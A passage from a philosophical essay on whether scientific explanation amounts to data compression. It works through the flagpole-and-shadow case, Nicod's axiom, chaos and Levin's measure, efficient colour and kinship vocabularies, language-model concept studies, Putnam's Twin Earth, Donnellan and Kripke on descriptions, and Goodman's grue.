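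McAllister also argued that compressible data would carry little information, so scientists would learn nothing by collecting more of them. But Wheeler points out that new data can show that the current best rule is wrong or that a better one exists. The claim that empirical data are wholly incompressible is therefore wrong. A weaker version is still defensible, because disturbances may take up most of the bits in a raw record, and no law removes those bits.

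Scientists usually leave such disturbances out. The law that a pendulum of length $l$ takes $2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$ to swing back and forth, where $g$ is the strength of gravity, ignores friction and air resistance. It also ignores the width of the swing, although a swing of 30 degrees to each side takes nearly 2% longer. Wheeler calls such laws lossy. The compressionist should therefore say that an explanation compresses the pattern in the data to within some acceptable error.

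### The flagpole and its shadow

Even when the data have a pattern, a short description may capture the wrong one. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand. Like Kepler's laws, the shorthand depends on real regularities, but they are regularities in Brahe's notation. They might help to shorten another book in the same notation, but they do not help to predict where Venus will be. A compressionist can accept this and reply that the stenographer compressed a book, whereas Kepler compressed the motions of the planets.

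That answer does not help with a standard example in which every number is about the world. A flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s$ when the Sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, and

$$h = s \tan\theta$$

Given the sun's angle, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or its height from the shadow. Yet the height explains the shadow, and the shadow does not explain the height. Suppose a record lists the height, angle and shadow length for 1,000 flagpoles, at 10 bits a number. Leaving out either the shadows or the heights reduces the record from 30,000 bits to 20,000 plus the formula, apart from small rounding corrections. An ideal code is equally long in both directions because the probability of a height and a shadow together does not depend on which we consider first.

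The philosopher James Woodward's causal account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), does distinguish them. In his view, an explanation lets us work out what would happen if someone intervened. Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a torch on its tip doesn't change the pole's height.

Kitcher's reply relies only on unification. We already explain the sizes of objects by how people made them or how they grew, and this pattern also covers objects in the dark. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern but no new conclusions. The reply works for flagpoles but not for planets. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' positions this year from their positions next year as easily as the reverse, with about the same number of starting values. Yet few people would say that next year's positions explain this year's. Eric Barnes raised a problem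 of this kind for Kitcher in 1992.

A compressionist can do better by including interventions in the data. Suppose that on 100 occasions somebody shortens the shadow with a torch, and the record gives the height and shadow before and after. Anyone who derives the height from the shadow will now be wrong every time and, at 10 bits per correction, will have to send 1,000 extra bits. Taking the height as given avoids these corrections. The false causal claim lengthens the message only because the record includes the torch. For one pole on one afternoon, with nobody interfering, the two directions take the same number of bits, although the height still explains the shadow. The compressionist therefore has to count what would have happened if someone had interfered as part of what an explanation compresses. The record doesn't show this, and it is the subject of Woodward's account.

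Wilkenfeld denies that understanding always requires causes, since proofs in mathematics have none. He also thinks that understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand can mainly involve seeing its role in starting the First World War, which was an effect of it. In Bas van Fraassen's variation on the flagpole example, somebody built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would fall on a certain spot. The shadow seems to explain the height, though, as Wilkenfeld notes, a causal theorist can say that the builder's intention explains it.

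He grants that every explanation of why an event occurred must mention causes. If we ask "why" and mean "what caused it", only causal information is useful. In his definition, the context imposes this restriction because it determines what information is useful. This answer is consistent, but it means the context rules out the shadow as an explanation before anyone compares lengths.

### A short axiom that is hard to use

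A description can be short and correct, and still be almost useless to a person. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom, with one rule of inference, is enough for the whole logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". If $p \mid q$ means "not both p and q", the axiom that Queloz and Beckmann discuss is

$$(p \mid (q \mid r)) \mid ((t \mid (t \mid t)) \mid ((s \mid q) \mid ((p \mid s) \mid (p \mid s))))$$

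In 1993, Paul Humphreys objected to unification accounts of explanation by pointing to logical systems that have fewer basic symbols and axioms than those in an ordinary logic textbook but give most readers less understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the total description is not really shorter, because the axiom is short but everything we want to say with it becomes longer. For example, "p if and only if q" becomes a formula with twelve letters and eleven strokes. This reply is weaker than it looks, because we can define "if and only if" once in terms of the stroke and then use the ordinary symbol. Such definitions add a fixed number of bits, however much reasoning follows, so the two systems differ little in length. But a person who starts from Nicod's axiom still needs long, unfamiliar derivations to reach simple results.

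In reply, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a system with only this one symbol, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Wilkenfeld says that for most of us, working with such a system means memorising rather than compressing. He does not think the strange symbol is the only difficulty, because Gottlob Frege's axioms use only the familiar "not" and "if", and later systems with more natural rules of proof still seem to him a step forward. This is a good reply, but it makes understanding depend on how much work people must do to unpack the compressed form, as well as on the number of bits.

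### Why three bodies are chaotic

Some explanations also save work. Newton's laws, together with the masses, positions and velocities of some stars at one moment, determine the stars' later paths. The laws and those starting values are probably close to the shortest possible description of the paths. Two stars orbit each other in a regular way, but the motion of three is usually chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Someone who knows the laws and the starting values may still want to know why the third star makes such a difference.

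The motion of two bodies is easier to predict than that of three, partly because two bodies move as if one of them were circling a fixed centre. Constant quantities, such as energy and angular momentum, then confine the orbit to a single ellipse, and nearly the same start gives nearly the same ellipse. With three bodies, the constant quantities confine the motion less tightly, and a close encounter can turn a small difference in approach into a large difference in direction.

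Chaos affects the length of a record of the bodies' paths, but explaining the chaos does not shorten that record. If small differences double every year, each additional year of prediction requires one more bit of precision in the starting values, even if we know why the differences double. With two bodies, differences grow only in proportion to time, so a prediction a hundred times longer requires about seven more bits.

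The explanation lets us predict whether many systems are chaotic without simulating them. A compressionist might answer that it compresses something else, such as a table of which systems are chaotic, but a short program can already print that table. The program simulates each system twice from almost the same start and prints "chaotic" if the two paths separate quickly. It needs Newton's laws and a rule for comparing paths, but nothing about constant quantities or close encounters.

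Wilkenfeld's definition can partly accommodate this, because it concerns what a person can generate with the abilities she has. He agrees with the philosopher Henk de Regt that scientists often show their understanding by predicting what kind of result a theory will give, without calculating it exactly. Someone who cannot run the simulations gains a great deal of information from the explanation. But MDL does not count the steps it takes to unpack a description.

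The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that does. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\,\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ that prints $x$, and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. A method that is a million times faster is then worth about 20 extra bits of program. For a person, that seems far too little. At one step a second, a million steps take more than eleven days, whereas most people could memorise another 20 bits in a minute. Levin's formula shows that we can count length and work together, but how many bits a step is worth depends on the reader.

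### What length can still tell us

A large saving is good evidence that a pattern is real, because a code chosen in advance rarely saves many bits on coin tosses. Explanations that use general laws often save many bits, as Newton's do for planets, moons, comets and tides. This is why many good explanations are also good compressions. But a large saving does not settle which way an explanation should run or how usable it is. It also does not show whether the pattern is in the planets or in the notation, since the stenographer's shorthand produces a large saving too.

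For a compression to count as an explanation, we would have to specify more than a record and a code. An explanation would be a short description that a particular person can use, in the time available, to answer a particular kind of question, including questions about what would happen if things were different. When two descriptions do this equally well, the shorter one is usually better because it is easier to remember and teach.

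A compressionist may correctly say that the theory already includes this, because every lossy code requires someone to decide what the receiver must recover, how much error is acceptable and what the receiver can do. But these decisions are what rule out the shadow as an explanation of the flagpole's height and make the account of close encounters worth having, even though that account saves no bits.

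## The argument that words are codes

An explanation in words can be short only because each word already stands for a great deal. The claim is that this is compression, and that the codebook is what the speakers already share. The best argument for it starts with ordinary nouns such as "bird" and "chair" rather than with science.

### From shared properties to a codebook

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, stated this view in two 2008 blog posts, *Entropy, and Short Codes* and *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*. We can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion.

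1. Some properties occur together more often than chance would produce, and a useful word names a group of things that share many such properties.
2. Someone who hears the word can therefore predict properties that the speaker did not mention.
3. The better a hearer can predict something, the fewer bits it takes to send.
4. So words shorten messages between people who know them, and a shared vocabulary is a codebook.

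Yudkowsky's first example is "human", which is a few syllables shorter than the definition "mortal featherless biped" and lets a hearer infer much more. Someone who learns that Socrates is human can also predict that he has broad nails and that hemlock would poison him. Listing everything of this kind would take a very long time.

Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin", meaning a person with green eyes and black hair, to show when a word saves nothing. Suppose one person in eight has green eyes and one in four has black hair. An ideal code then uses 3 bits for "green eyes" and 2 for "black hair". If the two properties are unrelated, one person in 32 has both, so a codeword for the combination takes 5 bits, the same as the phrase. If one person in 16 has both, the codeword takes only 4 bits. The word can also be useful if wiggins share some further property, such as a taste for ketchup. If neither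 is true, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, because people who define a word imply that it will help others make inferences.

The arithmetic also shows that the saving comes from knowing how the properties go together. If one person in 16 is a wiggin, half of all green-eyed people have black hair. After "green eyes", a hearer who knows this needs only 1 more bit, so the message takes 4 bits without any new word. The codebook therefore has to contain this knowledge as well as a list of words. In practice people still need the word, because "black hair" takes just as long to say however strongly the hearer expects it.

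Most categories have exceptions, but a speaker can name the category and then correct for them. In a comment under *Entropy, and Short Codes*, a reader describes objects with seven properties, each of which has two possible values. The blue objects are usually also egg-shaped, furry, flexible, opaque and luminous, and contain vanadium. The red ones usually have the opposite properties and contain palladium. Listing all seven properties takes 7 bits. If the two types are equally common and each property is exceptional in 2% of objects, naming the type takes 1 bit and correcting the exceptions takes about 1 more on average. Without the corrections, a hearer will sometimes be wrong about an object's properties.

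Yudkowsky also applies the argument to the length of words. Since codewords cannot all be short, the short words in an efficient language are for things that people mention often. "Chair" is shorter than both "recliner" and "furniture", and people use it more. One reader objects that some messages, such as those about tigers, are rare but urgent. Giving urgent messages more weight could meet this objection, but someone would have to choose the weights. The length of a word matters less for explanation than what the word groups together, because knowing that "chair" is a short word doesn't teach anyone about chairs.

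### Colour words

Other researchers have measured whether real vocabularies are efficient codes, which Yudkowsky did not do. Colour is a good test case because psychologists have a standard measure of how similar two colours look. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. The researchers added English and left 15 of the survey's languages out of the scoring because they had too few answers per chip.

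In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener works out from the word which colour she probably meant. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred, so it also covers similar shades. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

where $M$ is the speaker's meaning, $W$ is the word and $U$ is the colour. Each $I$ is a mutual information, which is the number of bits that learning one thing saves in describing another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how finely its words divide up the speaker's meanings. The second is its accuracy, or how much the words tell a listener about the colour. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced this formula in 1999 as the information bottleneck.

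The two terms differ because of the blur. Separate words for two nearly identical greens add complexity but tell the listener hardly anything new, while separate words for green and red add almost as much accuracy as complexity. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has one word for all colours. As $\beta$ increases, it gains categories until every chip has its own word.

Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the best possible vocabulary for each value of $\beta$ and measured how far each language fell short of its closest match. The average shortfall was 0.18, where 0 is the theoretical limit, compared with 0.70 for the same languages under an earlier measure of efficiency. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were all close to 1.03, and small changes in $\beta$ accounted for much of the difference between languages with few colour words and languages with many.

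To check whether almost any sensible vocabulary would score as well, the researchers shifted each language's categories around the colour wheel, creating 39 variants with the same number of words but different boundaries. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary scored higher than all 39 variants. If the position of the boundaries made no difference, this would happen in about one language in 40. This is the strongest evidence that colour words are efficient codes, because the variants differ from the real vocabulary only in where the categories lie.

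The model makes some mistakes, such as predicting that yellow should be among the first categories to appear. The languages with the fewest colour words have terms for black, white and red but no dominant term for yellow. The researchers also had to estimate from the naming data how often people need to mention each colour, so to avoid circularity they tested the model on languages left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that people mention all colours equally often, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24, but the predicted categories looked much less like the real ones.

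The result may not depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' colour names balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do, but only because the networks had to communicate in discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated how such names might develop over generations. Efficient, human-like names emerged most clearly when the simulated speakers both talked to each other and learned the names from earlier speakers.

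### Words for relatives

The bottleneck's complexity term counts the information in the messages but leaves out the bits it takes to learn the vocabulary. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, had accounted for learning the vocabulary in the case of words for relatives. They defined each term by combining simple properties, such as being a parent and being female, and measured a vocabulary's complexity by the smallest number of rules that generate it. They compared this complexity with how well a hearer can tell which relative the speaker means. For example, someone who hears the English word "brother" can't tell whether he is the elder or the younger, and needs 1 more bit to know if both are equally likely. Vietnamese has a separate word for each, so its speakers avoid the extra bit but have more words to learn.

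Kemp and Regier studied 487 kinship vocabularies covering 56 relatives and found that they come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. According to Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, there are about $10^{55}$ ways to divide that many relatives into categories. The real vocabularies use only a tiny fraction of these.

Levinson points out that the languages may be in that corner because many of them descend from one another. Common descent reduces the number of independent cases, though it would not explain why the ancestral vocabularies were efficient. He also notes that social organisation affects these vocabularies, with one type tending to occur in societies with clans that trace descent through the mother. Kemp and Regier used collections of text to estimate how often people need to mention each relative, but applied the same estimates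 to every language. *Kinship terminologies reflect culture-specific communicative need* uses Hindi and English to argue that this need varies by culture.

A measure of how efficiently a language names relatives needs to include the size of the codebook. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming*, point out that people do not confuse their relatives with each other as they confuse similar shades. Without that confusion, the bottleneck's complexity and accuracy are the same quantity, so every vocabulary lies on the optimal curve, even one with a single word for the whole family or one with a word that means "mother or grandson". Kemp and Regier's measure penalizes a word for "mother or grandson" because defining it takes extra rules.

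Researchers have reported similar efficiency in many other parts of language, including words for numbers, containers and quantities, according to *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*. All of this supports the saving claim, but it gives much less support to the sufficiency claim, because the speakers in these models never explain anything. They only have to get a listener to pick out a colour or a relative.

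### Whether human concepts are inefficient

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, report what looks like the opposite result, that people's categories compress less efficiently than those of language models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from three psychological studies of the 1970s. Participants in those studies had also rated how typical each item was of its category. The researchers extracted each item's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, from more than 40 models. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories.

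The groups matched the human categories better than chance. The average score in each model's best layer was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For the input layer, Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45, but none of the models in their detailed results scores above 0.29 there. Agreement about which items were typical was weaker. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and the researchers tested whether the embedding for "robin" was also closer to the one for "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

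To compare efficiency, they used a measure with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information the category gives about the item. Eight categories of equal size, for example, give 3 bits. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' groups had a lower, and therefore better, total than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that may be more useful for flexible reasoning.

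This comparison favours the models from the start. $D$ is a distance between a model's embeddings, so it measures how compact the human categories are in the model's representation rather than in people's minds. The k-means algorithm is also designed to minimise this distance, so for a given number of groups the human categories could hardly have scored better. And the formula adds bits to squared distances, so multiplying all of a model's embeddings by ten would change the balance between the two terms without changing the concepts.

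The measure also leaves out what people use their categories for. Zaslavsky and colleagues could score colour words by how similar colours look to people. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable standard, and instead used how close together the members of each group were. The two results are therefore compatible, since "furniture" may be a poor code for a model's embeddings but a good one for someone furnishing a flat. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) begin to take such purposes into account by training artificial speakers and listeners to be useful as well as accurate and simple.

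Shani and colleagues also compared $\mathcal{L}$ with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found no significant correlation ($r = -0.20$). They take this as a sign that efficient compression does not make a model more capable. But the comparison included only 13 models, so a correlation weaker than about 0.55 would not have been significant.

Language models do not always compress more than people. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had models repeatedly relearn colour vocabularies that were random at first. The vocabularies became more efficient by the bottleneck measure, as human ones do. Most models developed very simple vocabularies, and only Google's Gemini 2.0 produced the whole range found in human languages. This comparison with people is fairer because it uses the same measure as the study of human colour words.

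### What a title compresses

Names are a harder case for the argument than words for kinds of things. The two-word title *Moby-Dick* identifies a text of more than a million characters. If this is compression, it is far better than any file-compression program could achieve.

At Shannon's early figure for the redundancy of English, the novel takes about 2.4 million bits. Language models can encode it in fewer, partly because they use patterns across longer stretches of text. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the code length of English often continues to fall as a model sees more context, up to at least 10,000 characters. Even at half a bit per character, the novel would take more than 500,000 bits. But a hearer with a library of a million books needs only 20 bits to know which one the speaker means. In the notation of conditional complexity, $K(\text{text}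 \mid \text{library})$ is tiny compared with $K(\text{text})$. A language model that has memorised the novel could also encode it in very few bits, but only because it already contains a copy.

Those 20 bits depend on how many books the library has, not on what the books contain. Suppose every book were a million random letters. Nobody could compress any of them much, yet 20 bits would still be enough to pick one out. So the title seems only to point to a text that the hearer has stored elsewhere.

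The compressionist's answer is that we should count the cost of the codebook once and share it over all its uses. If an entry takes $S$ bits to store, and reduces the cost of each message from $a$ bits to $c$, then it pays for itself after $n$ uses, where

$$n > \frac{S}{a - c}$$

For the novel, $S$ and $a$ are both about 2.4 million bits and $c$ is 20, so storing a copy reduces the total number of bits once somebody sends the text a second time. This shortens the record of everything people send each other, but it doesn't shorten the novel, because the library still has to contain one complete copy.

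The answer works much better for general words. What most people know about birds in general would fit on a few pages, and it helps them describe billions of birds, including ones that neither speaker has seen. Suppose this knowledge takes 10,000 bits to learn and saves 10 bits each time somebody describes a bird. After 1,000 descriptions, it has saved as many bits as it took to learn. A codebook entry therefore compresses the things it covers if it is shorter than their separate descriptions put together. The entry for "bird" meets this condition, but the entry for *Moby-Dick* does not, because it covers one text and is exactly as long as that text.

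Most words in scientific explanations are general, so they can pass the test too. When a doctor explains a child's rash by saying "measles", the word covers millions of cases with the same virus and a similar course. Another doctor can predict from it that the child will have a fever and that an unvaccinated brother may soon be ill. A parent who has never heard of measles can't predict any of this, but can look the word up or ask someone who knows about the disease. The word therefore works as compression for the doctor but only as a pointer for the parent. Similarly, "noun gender" as a label for part of a neural network works as compression only for readers who already know what noun gender is.

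A defender of the argument can accept this, because every code requires a codebook, but then the argument explains only part of what a verbal explanation does. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that people who explain an AI system's predictions have to compress, because too much information overwhelms the reader, and also translate from the language of computation into the language of a practice such as medicine. The codebook argument accounts well for the compression, but it accounts for the translation only if the reader already has an entry for the pattern and the writer has matched the pattern to the right entry.

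## The argument that words are a different kind of representation

To match a pattern to the right word, a writer has to know what the word is about. But the sender and receiver of a code only have to agree on which codeword goes with which message, and the code works just as well if the messages are random letters. Those who think words are a different kind of representation have four main arguments, and a compressionist needs a separate reply to each. The arguments concern what words refer to, whether sentences are true, which vocabulary to use and what question an explanation answers.

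### What a word refers to

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He noted that messages often refer to things in the world, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Warren Weaver, in his introduction to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, added that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Nonsense can even carry more. Shannon produced one sample, which begins "XFOML", by choosing among 26 letters and a space with equal probability. Each of its characters carries 4.75 bits, about twice as many as a character of English by his estimate of redundancy.

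The argument from reference has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A codeword stands for whatever message the agreed decoding rule returns.
2. Two people can follow the same rule for a word, and have the same beliefs about it, while the word refers to different things for each of them.
3. So the rule does not settle what the word refers to, and a word is more than a codeword.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H₂O but a different compound, which he abbreviates as XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam supposes that a speaker on Earth at that time has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, down to his thoughts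 and feelings. He argues that the speaker on Earth still refers to H₂O when he says "water", and his twin refers to XYZ, because each means the same liquid as the stuff in his own lakes.

Putnam also gives an everyday example. He can't tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. He would make the same predictions about a tree from either word, but he would still be wrong to call a beech an elm.

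The compressionist can reply that the decoder includes more than one person's knowledge. Putnam's "elm" works because foresters can tell which trees it covers, so their knowledge belongs in the codebook. This reply handles elms but not water in 1750, when no expert could tell water from XYZ and any decoder made up of people then alive would have accepted XYZ as water. If Putnam is right that the word already excluded XYZ, the codebook has to include the actual substance in the lakes as well as what speakers knew.

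In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers the same difficulty in interpreting AI systems and suggests two ways around it. The interpreter can take facts about the system's environment into account, though it is hard to specify in advance which facts to include. Or she can use narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states, and write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Chalmers thinks this usually loses little explanatory power. That seems right for behaviour, since both of Putnam's speakers go to the well for the same reason.

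Reference matters more when people learn something new. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, but they could have discovered that some of what people called water was another liquid, and then people would have been wrong about what the word covered. When a sender and receiver change their decoding rule, they adopt a new code without having been wrong about the old one. But this difference does not matter for every purpose. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam allows that whether a translator adds a footnote about XYZ depends on why she is translating. A compressionist would call the footnote a correction that only some readers need.

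### Attempts to put meaning back

Some theorists have tried to explain reference in terms of information. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is F if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1. Chalmers groups this with theories in which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, a neuron in the visual system represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when they are present. The proposal explains how a state can be about something without anyone interpreting it. But a signal that meets Dretske's condition cannot be false, so he needed a further account of error. Chalmers adds that correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy.

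Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, instead count a system's information as meaningful if the system needs it to keep existing. To measure how much of the information is meaningful, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how long the rocks last, but birds that have hidden food can't find it if they are moved to a different forest, so more of them die. Suppose a bird's brain carries 50 bits of information about its forest, and scrambling 30 of them wouldn't affect its survival. If the bird needs all the rest, 20 bits are meaningful.

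This definition is as precise as Shannon's, and it separates useful correlations from useless ones. It is less helpful for sentences, which can be true or false. On this account, the meaning of a bird's memory is a set of probabilities for where the food is. If a squirrel has moved the food, the bird may look in the wrong place, but its memory isn't false. The definition also ties meaning to survival, and most scientific explanations don't help their readers survive.

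### Ties to particular evidence

Words can refer to one experiment or one document as well as to kinds of things. Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that compression destroys the links between words and particular things. Kelly distinguishes statistical structure, whatever recurs across many texts, from indexical structure, the recoverable link between a statement and the evidence behind it. Training a language model is a form of compression, so in Kelly's view it keeps what recurs. Phrases like "Smith (2019) shows that" recur, and the model learns when to write them. But Smith's finding is a fact about one text, so the model does not keep the link between the name and the paper. Larger models write more convincing citations without restoring the link. If a system also looks up documents, Kelly attributes any recovered link to the lookup.

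The coin example partly supports this argument, because anyone who receives only "about nine in ten land heads" doesn't get the evidence for it. But the evidence is missing only because the second part of the message was left out, and the full message loses nothing.

Kelly's claim about language models is also too strong. If thousands of papers cite Smith for the same finding, the pairing of name and finding recurs too, and a model can learn it. Kelly would answer that the model still did not read Smith's paper, judge what it supported and cite it for that reason. This may be true, but the same objection applies to a student who copies a reference from someone else's bibliography, which involves no compression.

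*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more general difficulty with deriving a law about all such models from the way they are trained. It argues that a model's training task reveals little about how the model performs it. Kelly similarly accepts in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the phrase "pattern matching" describes the task but reveals almost nothing about the algorithm. A citation without a proper link can still be useful. Khosrowi and Finn argue in *Can generative AI produce novel evidence* that generative AI's output can at least be evidence that other evidence exists, which gives a reader a reason to look for it.

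Despite these objections, scientists' explanations usually include names, dates and places that let a reader check them, and a short description of the pattern leaves these out.

### Whether the sentence is true

According to the argument from truth, explanations have to meet a standard that codes do not. A code succeeds if the receiver recovers the right item, and even a false description of the item can lead the receiver to it. But an explanation built on a false description is a bad one.

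*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) provides the standard test case. Someone at a party sees an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the question is still about that man, and someone who knows him can answer it. If there are 16 guests, the description conveys the 4 bits needed to pick one out, even though it is false.

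The philosopher Keith Donnellan contrasts this with a second party, held by a teetotallers' union. Its chairman hears that a man is drinking a martini and asks about him in the same words. If nobody is drinking one, his question has no straightforward answer. Donnellan calls the first use of the description referential, because any other way of picking out the man would have worked as well. He calls the second use attributive, because it concerns whoever fits the description.

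Saul Kripke replied in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). According to the course notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, he holds that we should separate what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. The guest refers to the man with the glass of water, but her words apply only to a man who is drinking a martini. Kripke asks us to imagine a language in which her phrase can only mean "whoever is the one man drinking a martini". Its speakers would sometimes be mistaken about what is in a glass, just as we are, and their hearers would still understand them. The martini example therefore does not show that the phrase has a special meaning that fits the man with the water.

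Both sides can use Kripke's reply. The hearer combines the words with the glass she can see and a guess about what the speaker believes, and a compressionist can count all of this as part of the code. But Kripke also distinguishes what words mean from what a hearer recovers with their help, and the argument from truth depends only on that distinction.

The compressionist can also appeal to corrections. The sender has to correct "the man drinking a martini" if the record includes what each guest drank, but not if it covers only who is who. Donnellan's distinction lets us predict which case we are in, since the drink matters only in the attributive use. Explanations mostly use descriptions attributively. When a doctor says that the virus behind a child's rash will also cause a fever, the prediction depends on there being such a virus, and pointing at the rash would not support it.

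Code length still does not measure truth, even though false descriptions usually add bits when they are part of an explanation. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 coin flips land heads. If the hearer has to fix her code in advance, the true sentence "some land heads and some land tails" gives her no reason to favour either side, so all 1,000 bits remain to be sent. The false sentence "about six in ten land heads" leaves 795. A description shortens the code by being close to the data, and a false description can be closer than a vague true one. Scientists often want closeness too, which is why they use a pendulum law that ignores friction. But they also know that the law ignores friction, which they could not learn from the number of bits it saves.

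### Green and grue

The argument from vocabulary is aimed at the sufficiency claim, that length alone determines which descriptions are good. A description's length depends on which words are basic, so if the claim were true, length would also have to determine which words should be basic. It cannot, because each vocabulary makes its own favoured descriptions short.

In Nelson Goodman's example, as presented in the course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. If people have observed 1,000 emeralds and all were green, then all were also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the next emerald.

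Whether a colour word seems complicated depends on which colour words a language treats as basic. "Grue" seems complicated to an English speaker because its definition mentions a time. Suppose another language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, where "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise. Its speakers would find "green" complicated for the same reason, because they would have to define it as "grue if observed before now, and bleen otherwise".

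The invariance theorem seems to offer a solution, since it limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between two languages. Suppose that defining one pair of colour words in terms of the other takes 50 bits. Speakers of the grue language then start with a 50-bit preference for "all emeralds are grue". Suppose also that each hypothesis assigns 99% probability to the colour it predicts. Each green emerald found from now on then adds $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, to the total for the grue hypothesis and almost nothing to the total for the green one. After eight such emeralds, the green hypothesis has the shorter total even in the grue language.

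But only emeralds from after the cut-off can do this. A million more from before it would leave the 50-bit preference unchanged, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. The theorem guarantees agreement once the deciding data are in, but we want an explanation partly so that we know what to expect before we have those data. The theorem is even less help with labels as short as "noun gender".

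A better reply is that we know more about emeralds than their colours. Emeralds owe their colour mostly to traces of chromium or vanadium, and we have no reason to think that these metals absorb light differently in stones that nobody has looked at. Someone who expects the next emerald to be blue has to add an exception to the physics of light. Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, argues that ordinary facts of this kind distinguish "green" from "grue". Goodman's argument needs the two descriptions to be perfectly symmetric, so that any evidence for one is equally good evidence for the other. According to Norton, the argument therefore defeats only methods that can't use such facts, like counting instances.

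This is also what people mean when they say that "green" comes closer than "grue" to naming a natural kind, a group whose members are alike because of how the world works. Natural kinds explain why ordinary words save bits, but they do not justify the sufficiency claim. If we rebuilt the whole grue language, with new words for chromium and for wavelengths of light, we could state its odd physics as briefly as ours. We would reject that language because it groups things wrongly, which we could not learn from the length of its sentences.

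### The question an explanation answers

The same fact can need different explanations, even when the vocabulary for describing it is good. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, which he called the contrast class, and it depends on what kind of answer counts as relevant. Two questions about the same fact can have different contrast classes, so a description of the fact, however short and accurate, cannot answer both.

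One case he discusses is a mayor with paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and few even of those. We can explain why the mayor got it rather than other people in the town by saying that he had untreated syphilis. But the same answer is useless if we ask why he got it rather than the other members of his club, who all have untreated syphilis too, and this second question may have no answer.

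Code length can represent this difference. Suppose that one person in 100 in the town has untreated syphilis, and that one in ten of these gets paresis. Reporting that a particular townsperson has paresis then takes about 10 bits, or 3.3 if we already know that he has syphilis. The answer "because he had syphilis" therefore shortens the report by 6.6 bits when the contrast is with the town. It doesn't shorten the report when the contrast is with the club, because everyone there has syphilis.

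So the compressionist can reply that the question is part of the distortion measure, the rule for which errors count. For the first question, the error that counts is failing to distinguish the mayor from other townspeople, and for the second it is failing to distinguish him from other club members. Mistakes about his age or politics do not count for either question.

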